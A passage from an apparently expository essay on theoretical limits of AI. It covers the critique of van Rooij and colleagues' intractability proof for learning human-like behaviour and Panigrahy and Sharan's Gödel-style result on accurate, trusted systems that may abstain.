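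To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The rest of the proof still holds, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have learned to do so successfully since 2012. The proof would also apply to an even simpler task, deciding whether the average brightness of an image is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Human thinking may be harder because it has to deal with situations of every kind, but van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not use this difference.

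Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. If every clause in the formula has only two items, a fast algorithm can solve it. A clause such as (p or q) means that if p is false, q must be true, and the algorithm only has to follow such implications and look for contradictions. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure, such as chess moves that nearly always follow the rules. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is hard to learn despite this structure, though nobody has shown that the structure makes it easy.

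The objection also undermines the paper's claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Clean data and a low standard of success make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every distribution may make it much harder.

This objection seems decisive. The theorem is a legitimate worst-case result about learning, but it doesn't establish that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

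### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would first need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, because nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to one described only informally. Van Rooij and colleagues specify the form of the data, but not which distributions could describe people. Requiring that an efficient process can generate the data isn't enough, because such a process could produce strings that no person would write, or labels computed by a cryptographic hash function, whose output is hard to reverse.

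The proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional networks, for instance, detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because objects can appear anywhere in them. No bias is best for every problem, but some bias might suit human behaviour very well. Guerzhoy acknowledges that this isn't a flaw in the original proof. If the distribution can be arbitrary, every learner will fail on some distributions, whatever its bias. The bias matters once the distribution is restricted to human behaviour.

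In the extreme case, a learner could have the right program built in and need no data. If human behaviour is computable, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, such a learner exists, although nobody knows how to write it. Learning one fixed distribution therefore can't be intractable in the formal sense, for much the same reason that a single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable. A hardness proof would need a family of possible human distributions, and defining that family would again require deciding what counts as human.

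Another possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so their behaviour must include functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. With pen and paper they can do more, but then the data might include their written steps, which can make learning much easier. Removing the steps or hiding a secret key may make the learning problem impossible, but also rather unnatural.

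The low standard of success is another problem for this repair. Suppose 1% of all situations ask for a yes-or-no answer that depends on a secret code, so a learner can only guess. If the learner is right 60% of the time in the rest, its overall accuracy is 59.9%, which easily meets the condition. Hard functions would prevent learning in this sense only if they made up nearly all of human behaviour.

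### The exchange since 2024

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that an efficient process can generate. This restriction narrows the theorem but still allows pseudorandom functions. In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij repeats the claim that scaling AI up to human-level cognition is intractable.

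Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. Skeptics may argue that human-level language is uncomputable, that producing it takes too much computation, that these models can't represent it, or that language isn't a computational process at all. He finds that a surprising number of the arguments are really claims that a model could produce human-level language but can't learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. The Ingenia theorem belongs in this group. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which made it possible to find the flaw.

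The same paper questions whether sceptics should assume that P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If P ≠ NP implies that producing such organisms is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event. His own point about worst cases offers an easier answer, because evolution had to solve only one instance, and P ≠ NP doesn't imply that this instance was hard. Evolution also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so Guerzhoy's argument bears more on the general claim that human-level systems are intractable to create than on the theorem about learning.

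### What success in practice tests

The success of neural networks on ImageNet refutes the claim that learning to classify those photographs is infeasible, but it doesn't refute any worst-case theorem, because the theorems allow many instances to be easy. Similarly, in two results from 2026, Ran-Milo and colleagues' language model learned to solve most of their hardest equation systems, and Jiang and colleagues' tool verified programs for most of its benchmark languages, despite discouraging worst-case theorems about both kinds of task. Each result is good evidence about problems from the same source and much weaker evidence about others.

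Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems will look human-like in loose tests and fail in rigorous ones. They cite studies in which this happened, but such failures are weak evidence that their theorem applies to people, because any imperfect system fails some tests, whether or not its task is intractable. The theorem also concerns a much lower standard than human-likeness. If it applied to human behaviour, feasible training couldn't reliably produce a system that does even slightly better than guessing once situations become complex. A model that correctly predicts 70% of people's yes-or-no answers far exceeds that standard, though it imitates people imperfectly.

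No single benchmark can strictly refute the claim, because "non-negligible" describes how the margin over guessing changes as n grows, and a benchmark's situations are limited in length. But accuracy that stayed well above guessing as situations became longer and more varied would be good evidence against it.

### Systems that may say "don't know"

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, reach a different kind of limit, which doesn't involve learning. The AI system they consider may answer a question or abstain. Their definitions are strict:

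- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trusts* the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Their first example is program verification, where the system has to determine whether a given program stops on every input. The proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing.

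1. Write a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's run on P.
2. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with the answer that P always stops. If not, G stops immediately.
3. Otherwise, G runs P on these same two inputs and then gives a different output from P's.
4. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops.
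5. Suppose A could conclude that G always stops. Give G its own text and the record of that conclusion. G would then have to give a different output from its own, which is impossible.

An accurate A therefore never outputs that G always stops. It can't output the opposite either, because that is false, so it must give no answer. But anyone who trusts A can use step 4 as a short proof that G always stops.

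In *planning*, the second task, the system has to find a series of moves from a starting state to a goal, or show that none exists. A running program can be treated as a planning problem, with each stage of the run as a state and stopping as the goal. For any accurate, trusted system that makes no random choices, there is a planning problem on which it answers "don't know", even though there is a short proof that the goal is unreachable.

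The third task, *graph reachability*, is to decide whether a path connects two points in a finite network, so the system could always find the answer by searching. The limit is on time. For a chosen number of steps T, one can write a program that runs A to predict whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A answers that it won't, the program stops, and otherwise it runs forever. An accurate A can't give that answer much before step T, because the program would then stop in time and make the answer wrong. Yet a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within T steps. If T is 10¹⁸ and A performs a billion steps per second, A would need about 32 years to give that answer.

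The result extends to other properties of programs, much as Rice's theorem extends Turing's. One is whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided the checking system always finishes and doesn't enter such states itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the accuracy requirement. If a system outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's true probability of halting only has to be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". For any such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

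The mathematics is sound, but the term "human-level reasoning" overstates the gap between people and machines. The person's proof assumes that A is accurate, and the hard problem is built around A. A second AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof. People face similar puzzles. If Alice never says anything false, she can't say "Alice will never say this sentence", although Bob can see that it is true. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior in general, unlike John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that human insight goes beyond what any machine can do.

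Under their definition of human-level reasoning, a single failure also disqualifies a system. They acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that questions about a system's own behaviour may come up in practice as AI systems become more general. Developers could train a new version, A′, to solve the problem built around A, but the same construction gives a new problem that A′ can't solve.
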